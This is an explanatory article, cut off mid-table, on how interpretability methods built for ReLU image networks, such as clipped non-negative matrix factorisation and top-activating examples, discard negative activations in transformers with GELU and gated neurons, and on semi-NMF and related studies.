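# What clipping, normalising and pooling discard when interpretability tools are moved to new architectures

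## What changed between ReLU image networks and transformers

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its activations, the weights that produce them and the gradients that describe how the output responds to small changes. Many of the field's tools were developed when researchers mostly studied image classifiers with the ReLU activation function. Researchers have since applied these tools to transformers, the design behind today's language models and many vision models. This often requires a small preprocessing step that changes the activations, gradients, weights or scores before the tool analyses or displays them, and that step can discard information.

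Ecco, an open-source library for inspecting transformer language models, can condense the activity of a model's neurons into a handful of patterns. This is useful because even DistilGPT-2, a small language model, has more than 18,000 neurons, too many to look at one by one. Ecco uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. The model's neurons produce some negative numbers, so the code on the documentation page for Ecco's *NMF* class first clips them, which means replacing every value beyond a limit, in this case below zero, with the limit itself. Ecco then displays the text with a small curve for each pattern, showing on which words it is active.

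Ecco uses scikit-learn, a general-purpose machine-learning library, for the factorisation. The page on scikit-learn's *NMF* defines the method only for non-negative matrices, and the library's tests, in Debian's *test_nmf.py*, require negative data to raise an error. The loss is silent because Ecco clips the negative values first, so no error occurs and the output has the same form as it would for data that met the tool's assumptions. Ecco's programmers knew about the negative values, and a comment in the source file notes that GPT-2's activation function allows small ones, but the chart does not show that they were clipped. Interpreto, a newer library for language models, makes this step explicit. In the reference page for its *Optimization-based Dictionary Learning*, forcing the activations to be positive is a named option, off by default.

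The comment is accurate for GPT-2, and the loss on any single neuron is small. The same line of code would also run without error on a model whose negative activations are dozens of times larger, even though the loss could be much greater.

### The ReLU convolutional network

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation, and passes this sum through an activation function. ReLU returns positive pre-activations unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A convolutional network applies each set of weights at every position in the image. Each set, or channel, therefore produces a grid of activations that roughly maps where some pattern occurs in the image.

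Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, lay out a typical small network of this kind. A colour photograph enters as a 32 × 32 grid with three values per position. Convolutions raise the number of channels to 96 and then to 192, while the grid shrinks to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and finally 6 × 6. A global average pool then replaces the 36 values of each channel by their mean, and the classifier computes its scores for ten classes from the 192 means. (Pooling, in general, is the reduction of many values to a single one, by a mean, a maximum or a selection.)

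ReLU image networks are easy to build interpretability tools for. Their activations are never negative, so *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) could apply non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) after only flattening the grid into a list of positions. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the next layer. Each grid position corresponds to a region of the image, so a tool can overlay its scores on the image. The classifier receives only the averages over positions, so every position has equal weight.

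A network can have some of these properties without the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained their network with GELU, a smooth activation function, and that version still has a grid, but its activations can be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that the original transformer used ReLU. We can therefore infer rather little from an architecture's name about which properties a network has, and each assumption needs to be checked separately.

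### The transformer block

A transformer works on tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, and in a vision transformer they are usually square patches of the image. Each token has a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and every layer of the network adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Writing h for it, Barez and colleagues give the two steps of a block as

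h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

with the normalisation layers left out for simplicity. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other's value the first one receives. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each token on its own. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix to get the pre-activations of a wide layer of neurons, applies the activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. If one writes out the sums over all layers, the final vector equals the token's input embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added along the way.

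The residual stream is a sum of signed vectors with no activation function applied to the total, so its entries can be negative even in a transformer whose neurons use ReLU. It therefore matters whether a tool reads the neurons or the stream.

Transformer tokens also do not form a grid the way positions in a convolutional network do. Text is one-dimensional. In a vision transformer, the patches start in rows and columns, but a single attention layer can carry information from any patch to any other, whereas a convolution mixes only neighbours. A token deep in the network may therefore not represent the patch it began with.

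Tokens can also serve different purposes. Many vision transformers add a class token, which corresponds to no image patch, and read the classification from it. BERT-style language models do much the same. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the library of that name, therefore recommends taking activations from the class token for classification and from individual tokens for text generation. Averaging over all tokens would weight their vectors equally, even though they contribute unequally to the model's computation.

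### Activation functions, plain and gated

Four activation functions cover most of the models that matter here:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SwiGLU(g, u) = SiLU(g) · u

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and SiLU also goes by the name Swish. ReLU, GELU and SiLU take one number each, and their outputs agree closely for large positive inputs:

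| Input x | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

For negative inputs, the smooth functions fall below zero and then rise back towards it as the input becomes more negative. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75, and SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 near x = −1.28. Quite different pre-activations can therefore share an output. For example, GELU returns almost the same number for −0.5 as for −1, and an output very close to zero may come from a pre-activation near zero or from a strongly negative one.

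Neurons with smooth activation functions such as GELU rarely output exactly zero. *λ-GELU* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández et al., 2026) lists pruning, interpretability and formal verification methods that assume ReLU or a similar function. One of the pruning methods finds redundant neurons by counting how often each outputs exactly zero. The method still runs on a GELU network, but the count is much less informative.

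Some newer tools introduce zeros themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A training penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of entries in use low, so nearly all of them have a coefficient of zero on any one token. An SAE can reconstruct both positive and negative activations, even when its coefficients are never negative, because the dictionary entries are vectors that can contain negative values.

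SwiGLU departs further from ReLU. It is a gated activation function. Each neuron computes two values from its input using separate sets of weights, passes one (g, the gate) through SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other (u). *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting such neurons, names OLMo and Llama as language models that use SwiGLU, and Gemma as one that uses a close relative with GELU in place of SiLU. The neuron's output no longer has a lower bound. With g = 3, it is about 11.4 for u = 4 and about −11.4 for u = −4. A negative gate gives weaker outputs for the same u, roughly −1.1 and 1.1 respectively when g = −1.

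In that last case, two negative readings produce a positive activation. Because a gated neuron's output can have the same sign for different combinations of readings, Gerstner and Schütze keep the four combinations of signs apart. Clipping the negative activations in a gated model deletes some that are as strong as any it keeps. The reasoning behind Ecco's line of code, that the negative values are small, holds for GELU but not for gated neurons.

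### Normalisation layers

In most current transformers a normalisation layer rescales each token's vector before attention reads it, and another does so before the MLP. The two common versions, for entry i of a vector x, are

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √(m + ε)

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of that one vector, m is the mean of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The multipliers γ and offsets β are learned in training and fixed afterwards. The vector (3, 1, −1, −3), for example, has mean 0 and variance 5. Without γ, β and ε, either formula turns it into roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), and gives the same result for (30, 10, −10, −30), a vector ten times as long.

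Convolutional networks of the ReLU period also used normalisation, but it was commonly batch normalisation, which after training divides by stored constants that a tool can treat as weights. In a transformer, the divisor changes from token to token and depends on everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Suppose an attention head makes the same contribution in two sentences, but in the second sentence the other components have doubled the overall size of the token's vector. After normalisation, the head's contribution is half as large in the second sentence as in the first.

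Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it amounts to an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) and a single rescaling factor. This argument depends on the input being fixed, because the rescaling factor changes from one input to another.

### Exact rewrites and lossy steps

Some preprocessing steps lose nothing. An exact rewrite changes the numbers that a tool works on and leaves the model's output the same for every input. The multipliers γ are the standard example. The layer after the normalisation multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and for any normalised vector z

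W(γ ⊙ z) = (W · diag(γ)) z

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(γ) is the matrix with γ along its diagonal. One can therefore build γ into W once and for all. The offsets β go into the next layer's bias in the same manner.

A lossy step changes the function, so running the model on the changed values would give different outputs for at least some inputs. Clipping is usually lossy because −0.1 and −11 both become 0, and no later calculation can recover the difference.

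Whether clipping, averaging or freezing a normalisation scale is exact depends on the network. Setting negative values to zero leaves ReLU activations unchanged. It shifts a GELU activation by at most 0.17, but can shift a SwiGLU activation by any amount. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's image network, the class scores before the final softmax are a linear function of the channel means, so scoring the averaged activations gives the same result as scoring each position and averaging the scores. Some class heatmaps rely on this. A vision transformer that classifies from its class token never computes the average over patches. A normalisation scale frozen at its measured value reproduces the model's output for the input on which it was measured, but becomes an approximation once the tool removes or alters a component.

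In a gated neuron, reversing the signs of both the weights that produce u and the neuron's output weights changes the sign of every activation but leaves the model's output exactly the same. Clipping then deletes the values it would previously have kept. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore produce different charts, and their behaviour gives no reason to prefer one chart over the other.

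The assumptions at stake, and the property of transformers that breaks each of them, are these:

| Assumption | What breaks it in a transformer |
|---|---|
| Non-negative values | Residual-stream entries and the outputs of GELU, SiLU and gated neurons can be negative |
| Zero means off | Smooth activation functions rarely return an exact zero |
| Spatial grid | Attention links distant tokens directly, text is a sequence, and a class token has no position in the image |
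| Fixed scale | LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide each token's vector by a measure of its own size |
| Comparable tokens | Tokens have different roles, and the model may read its answer from only one of them |

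## Setting negative activations to zero before matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) depends directly on the first of these assumptions, that activations are never negative. It starts from a data matrix A with one row for each image position or token and one column for each channel or neuron. The user picks a small number k, and an algorithm searches for two smaller matrices, H and W, whose product comes close to A:

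minimise ‖A − HW‖² subject to H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Each of the k rows of W, called a factor, is a pattern of activity across the neurons. Each row of H holds the coefficients for one token, the amounts of each factor that add up to that token's activations. For example, if the factors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a token with coefficients 2 and 1 has activations 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3).

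The factors are easy to read because the terms in such a sum cannot cancel. If a factor has a large coefficient on a token, its whole pattern is present in that token's activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) achieves a smaller squared error for the same k, but its components have negative entries. One component may add 5 to a neuron while another subtracts 5, so that neither contribution is visible in the data. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* gives this cancellation as the reason for preferring NMF.

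In NMF, a data matrix with many zeros also rules out many candidate factorisations. If a neuron's activation is zero on a token, an exact factorisation cannot use, for that token, any factor that includes the neuron, because no other factor can subtract its contribution.

### NMF on ReLU networks

ReLU networks need no preprocessing because their activations are never negative. *Deep Feature Factorization* used the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, on small sets of related photographs. The method stacks the activations at every position in all the images as rows of one matrix, then reshapes each column of H into one heatmap per image. On photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three distinguished arms from legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The order of the rows doesn't affect the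 factorisation, so NMF needs a spatial grid only for drawing the heatmaps.

By 2021, NMF was an established technique for this purpose. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied it to AlphaZero, a network that had learned chess by playing against itself. Most of their study tested for concepts that chess players had already named. NMF doesn't require concepts to be named in advance, and they used it on each layer to look for factors related to the choice of move.

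AlphaZero's network has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output much as a transformer does. But unlike a transformer, it applies ReLU after each addition, so the running total also stays non-negative.

### What clipping does to signed data

Suppose two neurons have the activations (3, −2) on one token and (3, −5) on another. Clipping turns both into (3, 0), so the factorisation receives two identical rows and cannot recover the difference for any choice of k.

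Clipping can also create apparent structure. The activations (3, −2) and (−3, 2) are exact opposites, so a single direction with a signed coefficient describes both. Clipping turns them into (3, 0) and (0, 2), which share no active neuron, so a chart would show two unrelated patterns.

The measured quality of the fit does not reflect what clipping removed, because the tool compares its result with the clipped matrix. In the first example, the single factor (3, 0) reproduces the clipped data perfectly, but its squared error against the original activations is 29 out of a total of 47, or 62 percent. One can compute this share before running the factorisation.

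Clipping also makes NMF treat a neuron at −5 like a ReLU neuron at zero, which contributes nothing to the next layer. The neuron at −5 actually contributes a good deal, in the direction opposite to its output weights.

Shifting the data is an alternative to clipping. Adding 5 to the second neuron turns the first example into (3, 3) and (3, 0), which keeps the two tokens distinct. However, the most negative value in the sample becomes zero, and an original value of zero becomes 5. The factors must then reproduce this constant as well as the patterns of interest, and a zero in the factors no longer means that a neuron was off.

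### Whether small negatives are harmless

The comment in Ecco's code justifies clipping on the grounds that GELU's negative outputs are small. This argument has some merit, because no GELU output falls below about −0.17, and NMF minimises squared errors, so large activations dominate the fit. A chart of ten patterns over one sentence would probably look much the same with or without the negative values.

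However, the limit applies to each neuron separately, so the total loss across many neurons can still be large. As an invented example, suppose that on one token 200 of DistilGPT-2's roughly 18,400 neurons output 1 and all the others output −0.1. The squares of the positive activations add up to 200 and those of the negative ones to about 182, so clipping removes nearly half of the total. This loss would matter less if the negative values hardly varied between tokens, because they would then tell us little.

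The second matrix of the MLP adds up the contributions of all neurons, including those with negative activations, so the model does not discard these values. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) traces the habit of looking only at high positive values to rectified networks, where negative values are inactive. It argues that language models use negative pre-activations to distinguish syntax.

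The negative outputs of gated neurons can be as large as their positive ones, so clipping them cannot be justified on the grounds that they are small. If the multiplier u is distributed symmetrically around zero for any given gate value, clipping removes on average half of the total squared activation. The same is true for any entry of the residual stream that is distributed symmetrically around zero.

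### What existing tools do with negative values

Ecco stacks the neurons of all the collected layers into one matrix before clipping it, and by default computes ten factors. It factorises activations only from text that the user has supplied or generated, so there can be no more factors than tokens. The resulting object stores the clipped matrix under the name "activations", so a user who inspects it later may conclude that the original activations included no negative values.

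Other libraries leave more to the user. Interpreto has an option that forces activations to be positive. The Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)*, a documentation page for the library Overcomplete, defines the method for network activations but specifies a non-negative matrix as input. Users must therefore decide how to handle a transformer's negative activations before applying it.

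CRAFT extracts concepts from image classifiers by applying NMF to the activations of image crops. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* that researchers had applied CRAFT and related methods only to convolutional classifiers. When these classifiers use ReLU, the activations are never negative, so there is nothing to clip. Transformer versions of CRAFT may handle negative values in different ways, so it is worth checking each version's code.

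### Convex NMF and semi-NMF

Two variants of NMF accept signed data, so they need no clipping. Both keep the coefficients non-negative but differ in the constraint on the factors:

| Method | Data | Factors | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| Convex NMF | Any sign | Weighted averages of the data | Non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | Any sign | Any sign | Non-negative |

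Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, used convex NMF. They wanted to find recurring concepts in video transformers, such as containers that hide an object. Their method groups a layer's activations into connected regions of space and time and averages each region into one vector. Earlier studies of image networks had sorted such vectors into concepts with NMF. Kowal and colleagues ruled this out because GELU produces negative activations. Instead they minimised

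‖T − TGC‖²

where T is the data and G and C are non-negative. The entries of G are weights that add up to one, so that each column of TG is a weighted average of columns of T.

In the usual layout of convex NMF, each column of the data is one example, so every factor is a weighted average of real activation vectors. Equal weights on (3, −2) and (3, −5) give the factor (3, −3.5), which keeps the negative value. This constraint keeps factors close to the activations the model produces. But if every example contains the same background pattern, every factor will contain it too.

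GELU is only one reason NMF does not fit these models. Much of the study by Kowal and colleagues concerns attention heads, whose outputs are weighted sums of signed value vectors and would have negative entries even if the neurons used ReLU. The study's comparison with a baseline does not isolate the effect of convex NMF on the results, because the two methods also select regions and rank concepts differently.

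Semi-NMF minimises the same ‖A − HW‖² as NMF but requires only H ≥ 0, leaving the factors in W unconstrained. With the factors (1, 0) and (0, −1), it reproduces the activations (3, −2) and (3, −5) exactly and keeps them distinct, with coefficients (3, 2) and (3, 5).

Semi-NMF also solves a problem specific to gated neurons. As the previous section explained, one can reverse the sign of such a neuron's activations without changing the model's behaviour, but this changes the data that clipped NMF receives. In semi-NMF, the arbitrary choice of sign does not matter, because reversing that neuron's entry in every factor gives exactly the same fit with the same coefficients.

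Parekh and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the residual stream of a model that writes image captions. Its language model, OPT-6.7B, has ReLU neurons, so NMF would have suited the neurons. The residual stream has negative entries all the same, and for this reason they rejected NMF. For a word such as "dog", they collected the vector from which the model predicted that word in many different images, and split these vectors into 20 concepts by minimising

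‖A − HW‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of H)

with H ≥ 0 and no factor longer than 1. The added term favours explanations that use few concepts per image. Without the limit on length, the algorithm could avoid the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the factors to match.

Parekh and colleagues describe semi-NMF as new to concept extraction, but Barez and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that had already used a similar factorisation, with signed factors and non-negative coefficients, on the language model BERT.

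### Semi-NMF on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) report the most detailed test of semi-NMF on language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They factorised the MLP activations of GPT-2 Small, which uses plain GELU, and of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have gated neurons.

The data came from 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts, and the number of factors ranged from 100 to 400. The algorithm alternates between improving the factors and improving the coefficients. At each step it keeps only the largest 1 percent (5 percent for GPT-2) of each factor's entries by absolute value and sets the rest to zero, so each factor in Llama combines about 140 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. This also discards information, but it treats positive and negative entries equally.

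The first experiment tested whether a factor detects a recognisable concept. GPT-4o-mini described each factor from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones that did not. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues recorded the highest cosine similarity between the factor and any token's activations. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for fitting sentences to the average for neutral ones, so a positive score means the factor responds more to its concept than to neutral text.

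More than three quarters of the factors scored above zero across the layers and models tested. On Llama, the mean score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, these means correspond to ratios between about 1.6 and 20. Semi-NMF did roughly as well as large published SAEs, and better than SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same sentences with the same number of features.

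The second experiment tested whether the factors influence what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the words "I think that" and amplified one factor while the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each combination. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting.

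Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often equalled or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. However, the absolute scores were low, given a maximum of 2. On Llama they averaged 0.10 in the first layer, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last. They also varied widely between factors, with standard deviations of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.18 in those layers.

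The comparison with SAEs has several limitations. The SAEs trained on the same data had only 100 features and 200 training sentences, and Shafran and colleagues report that their training was unstable. The published SAEs were much larger, but they took the MLP's output as input instead of its neuron activations. In the later layers, the factors and SAE features were described using the words they promote, which makes it easier for steering to produce text that matches the description. Because this applied to both methods, it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking. GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed strongly with human ratings on a sample of 50 examples (a rank correlation of 0.8).

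Another experiment gives more specific evidence that the factors correspond to something in the model. Shafran and colleagues found a set of neurons shared by the factors for all seven days of the week. Amplifying this set in GPT-2 Large raised every day's logit (the model's score for a word before conversion to a probability) by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in Sunday's factor raised the logit for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the logits for the other days by 0.4 to 2.0. The separation was not perfect, since the neurons found only in Saturday's factor also raised the logit for "Sunday" by 0.7.

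### What semi-NMF still assumes

Semi-NMF loses part of what makes NMF easy to interpret. Its coefficients can still only add factors, but the factors can have entries of opposite sign, which cancel when added. For example, adding (1, 1) to (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which no longer shows that the second neuron was part of both patterns.

Semi-NMF's solution is also less well determined than NMF's. Barez and colleagues note that NMF has a unique solution under certain conditions, for example if each factor occurs almost alone in at least one example. Semi-NMF without further constraints always has more than one solution. The activations (3, −2) and (3, −5) had the coefficients (3, 2) and (3, 5) for the factors (1, 0) and (0, −1). The factors (1, 1) and (0, −1) reproduce them equally well, with coefficients (3, 5) and (3, 8). The two neurons share a pattern in this second solution but not in the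 first.

Limiting each factor to a few neurons reduces the number of possible factorisations. Shafran and colleagues also got similar scores with three ways of initialising the algorithm, but the factors could still have differed.

Semi-NMF requires non-negative coefficients, so it treats a concept as either absent or present to some degree. If a model represents warm and cold as opposite ends of one direction, semi-NMF needs two factors for it, just as clipped NMF does, but it preserves the values at both ends. The user must still choose the number of factors. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500, whereas SAEs often have many thousands of features. Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small evaluations, with few systematic comparisons at large scale.

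None of these studies compares clipped and unclipped factorisation. Kowal and colleagues and Parekh and colleagues rejected NMF because their data contained negative values, and Shafran and colleagues did not include a clipped version among their baselines. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing for NMF "may distort" the structure of the activations, but do not measure the effect. The case against clipping is therefore based on arithmetic, which is strong for gated neurons and the residual stream and weaker for GELU. A direct test would factorise the same activations from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 with both clipped NMF and semi-NMF, then compare how well the factors steer each model. If the damage from clipping depends on the size of the negative values, it should be much greater in Llama.

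## Describing neurons by their largest positive activations

Researchers use factorisation to look for patterns across many neurons at once, but they more often study neurons one at a time. They collect the inputs on which a neuron's activation is highest, called top-activating examples, and look for what these inputs have in common. This procedure leaves the activations unchanged, but it discards everything below the top of the ranking, where negative activations always come last.

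### Thresholds for image channels, scales for text neurons

An early automated version came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They ran image classifiers on pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures. For each channel they chose a threshold T that only 0.5 percent of its activations exceeded, counting every grid position in every image:

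P(a > T) = 0.005

The positions above the threshold, enlarged to the size of the image, form a mask M. If L is the outlined area for some concept, the overlap between the two is

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

with both areas added up over the whole dataset. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. On a 14 × 14 grid, 0.5 percent amounts to about one position per image. In a ReLU network, the values below the threshold are zeros and weaker positive activations, so the method ignores a good deal but never a negative value.

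Tools for language models replaced the outlined pictures with text. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda built in 2022, shows the passages that most strongly activate each neuron in a range of models. Neuronpedia, a platform for browsing the internal features of language models, offers an automatic explanation method that still relies on the strongest activations. It gives a language model the 24 tokens around each peak, along with the token at the peak.

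In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) also automated the interpretation of a neuron's top passages. They recorded the activations of GPT-2 XL's neurons on 64-token passages. GPT-4 received each neuron's top passages as a list of tokens and activations, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports that the five highest activations worked best as evidence and that adding lower ones reduced the score.

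Before giving GPT-4 the activations, Bills and colleagues rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of scale and states that the neuron's maximum becomes 10 and every negative value becomes 0. On GPT-2 XL, this clipping removes very little that rounding would have kept. If a neuron's maximum is 5, one step on the scale is 0.5, about three times the size of GELU's lowest output, which would therefore round to 0 anyway. The same rule discards much more information from gated neurons, which have strong negative activations.

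*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations by checking whether each neuron activated on all the text its explanation covered and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons they described had little or no effect. The audit covers explanations of only one 2019 model and does not show how much of the error came from looking only at the largest activations.

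### How much of a neuron's effect the top examples carry

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this for ResNet-50, an image classifier with ReLU. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and in loss on every ImageNet validation image. The average of these two changes, each as a share of the network's total, is the channel's impact on that image. They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and added up the absolute impacts from the top down:

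| Images included, highest activation first | Share of the channel's total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2 percent therefore has seven or eight times the impact of an average one, but these images are so few that together they account for almost none of the total. One popular method describes a channel from its top 15 images, which correspond to the first row of the table. Impact is more concentrated in later layers, where the top 0.2 percent of images carry 2.0 percent of it, compared with 0.3 percent in the first convolution.

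Describing a neuron only by its largest activations can miss other concepts that activate it more weakly. In one channel of the last block, the highest activations come from snow and skiing, and lower ones from dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to activations across the whole range.

ResNet-50 has no negative activations, so all of this loss comes from ignoring weaker positive ones. In a transformer, a list of top-activating examples also leaves out the negative activations.

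### Removing negative pre-activations from a running model

One can test whether a model uses its negative values by removing them while the model runs. Kong, Ning and colleagues did this in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (ICLR 2026), for a small group of neurons that they had reason to think unusual.

To find these neurons, Kong and colleagues ran each model on Wikipedia text and collected every neuron's pre-activations. They shifted and scaled each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution. This distance is the average amount the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Most neurons have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so their distance is small. The neurons with the largest distances, which they call Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different pre-activations for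 inputs that are close together.

The intervention replaces the pre-activation a of each selected neuron by

a′ = max(a, 0)

and leaves everything else in the model alone. In most experiments it applied to the top 1 percent of neurons in every layer, which in Llama 3.1 8B is about 143 of 14,336. One control did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The other control used the neurons with the smallest distances, and included as many of them as it took to damage the model's general predictions equally. The measure of damage was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text.

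Perplexity doubled when clipping covered 2 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 5 percent in Qwen3 8B. Clipping random neurons had a far smaller effect. To match the damage from the top 1 percent, Kong and colleagues had to clip about 20 percent of the least unusual neurons in Qwen, 35 to 40 percent in Llama and 50 percent in Mistral.

They then tested grammar on two benchmarks, BLiMP and TSE. Both consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering many constructions. TSE has about 350,000 and concentrates on three, including the agreement of verbs with their subjects. Guessing gives 50 percent. The results, in percent correct, were:

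| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | Top 1% clipped | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, while the matched control slightly improved their performance. The losses on BLiMP were modest, between about 2 and 5 points. Clipping only the first four layers of Llama raised the error by 20 percent on one of TSE's constructions, words such as "ever" that need a negative context.

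Llama showed the opposite result on eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. Clipping the unusual neurons raised the error by about 4 points on average, while clipping the matched control group raised it by about 11. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, clipping the unusual neurons lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 76.2 percent, and clipping the control group lowered it to 60.4 percent. Kong and colleagues conclude that the two groups of neurons have different functions. The Qwen results fit this conclusion less well, because clipping the top 1 percent of neurons did more harm than clipping the control group on four of the eight benchmarks.

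One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a model with plain GELU, may carry grammatical information in its negative range. Kong and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that this neuron separated most, given how similar the inputs were. Most of the pairs contrasted function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero than the other. GELU turns a pre-activation of −3 into −0.004 and one of −0.75 into −0.17, so part of the difference reaches the next layer. Clipping sets both values to zero. A list of top-activating examples for this neuron would not include either word of such a pair.

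This mechanism depends on the activation function, since ReLU would turn both pre-activations into zero. Kong and colleagues compared unusual neurons in Pythia with some in OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model of similar size. In OPT, most pre-activations formed a single bell-shaped peak below zero, with a slightly uneven tail on the positive side. In Pythia, the main peak lay near zero and the negative side had several distinct clusters. This difference would be expected if a model develops structure in the negative range only where it can affect the model's output, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in more than their activation functions.

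In another experiment, Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative outputs instead of deleting them. Doing this to the top 2 percent of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, more than deleting their positive outputs did. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that the sign itself carries information. But reversing a value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

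Removing the negative pre-activations of a random 1 percent of neurons had hardly any effect, so the usual practice of ignoring negative values may do little harm for a typical neuron. But a tool that clips does so to every neuron at once, and the matched control shows that the small losses add up. Llama's score on ARC Easy fell by about 20 points when 40 percent of its neurons lost their negative pre-activations. The negative range matters most for a selected minority of neurons, which a user would not recognise from their top-activating examples.

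The results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen also come from a different kind of clipping than Ecco's. In these gated models, Kong and colleagues clipped the gate g before its activation function, which sets the neuron's output to zero whenever g is negative. This left the neuron's large negative outputs, which occur when g is positive and the multiplier u is negative. Clipping the outputs instead would have removed those and kept some that Kong and colleagues removed. The two methods have the same effect only in models with plain activation functions, such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

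### The four sign combinations of a gated neuron

The sign of a gated neuron's activation, SiLU(g) · u, depends on both readings. A negative gate gives only a weak activation unless u is very large:

| Gate g | Multiplier u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be strong |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be strong |
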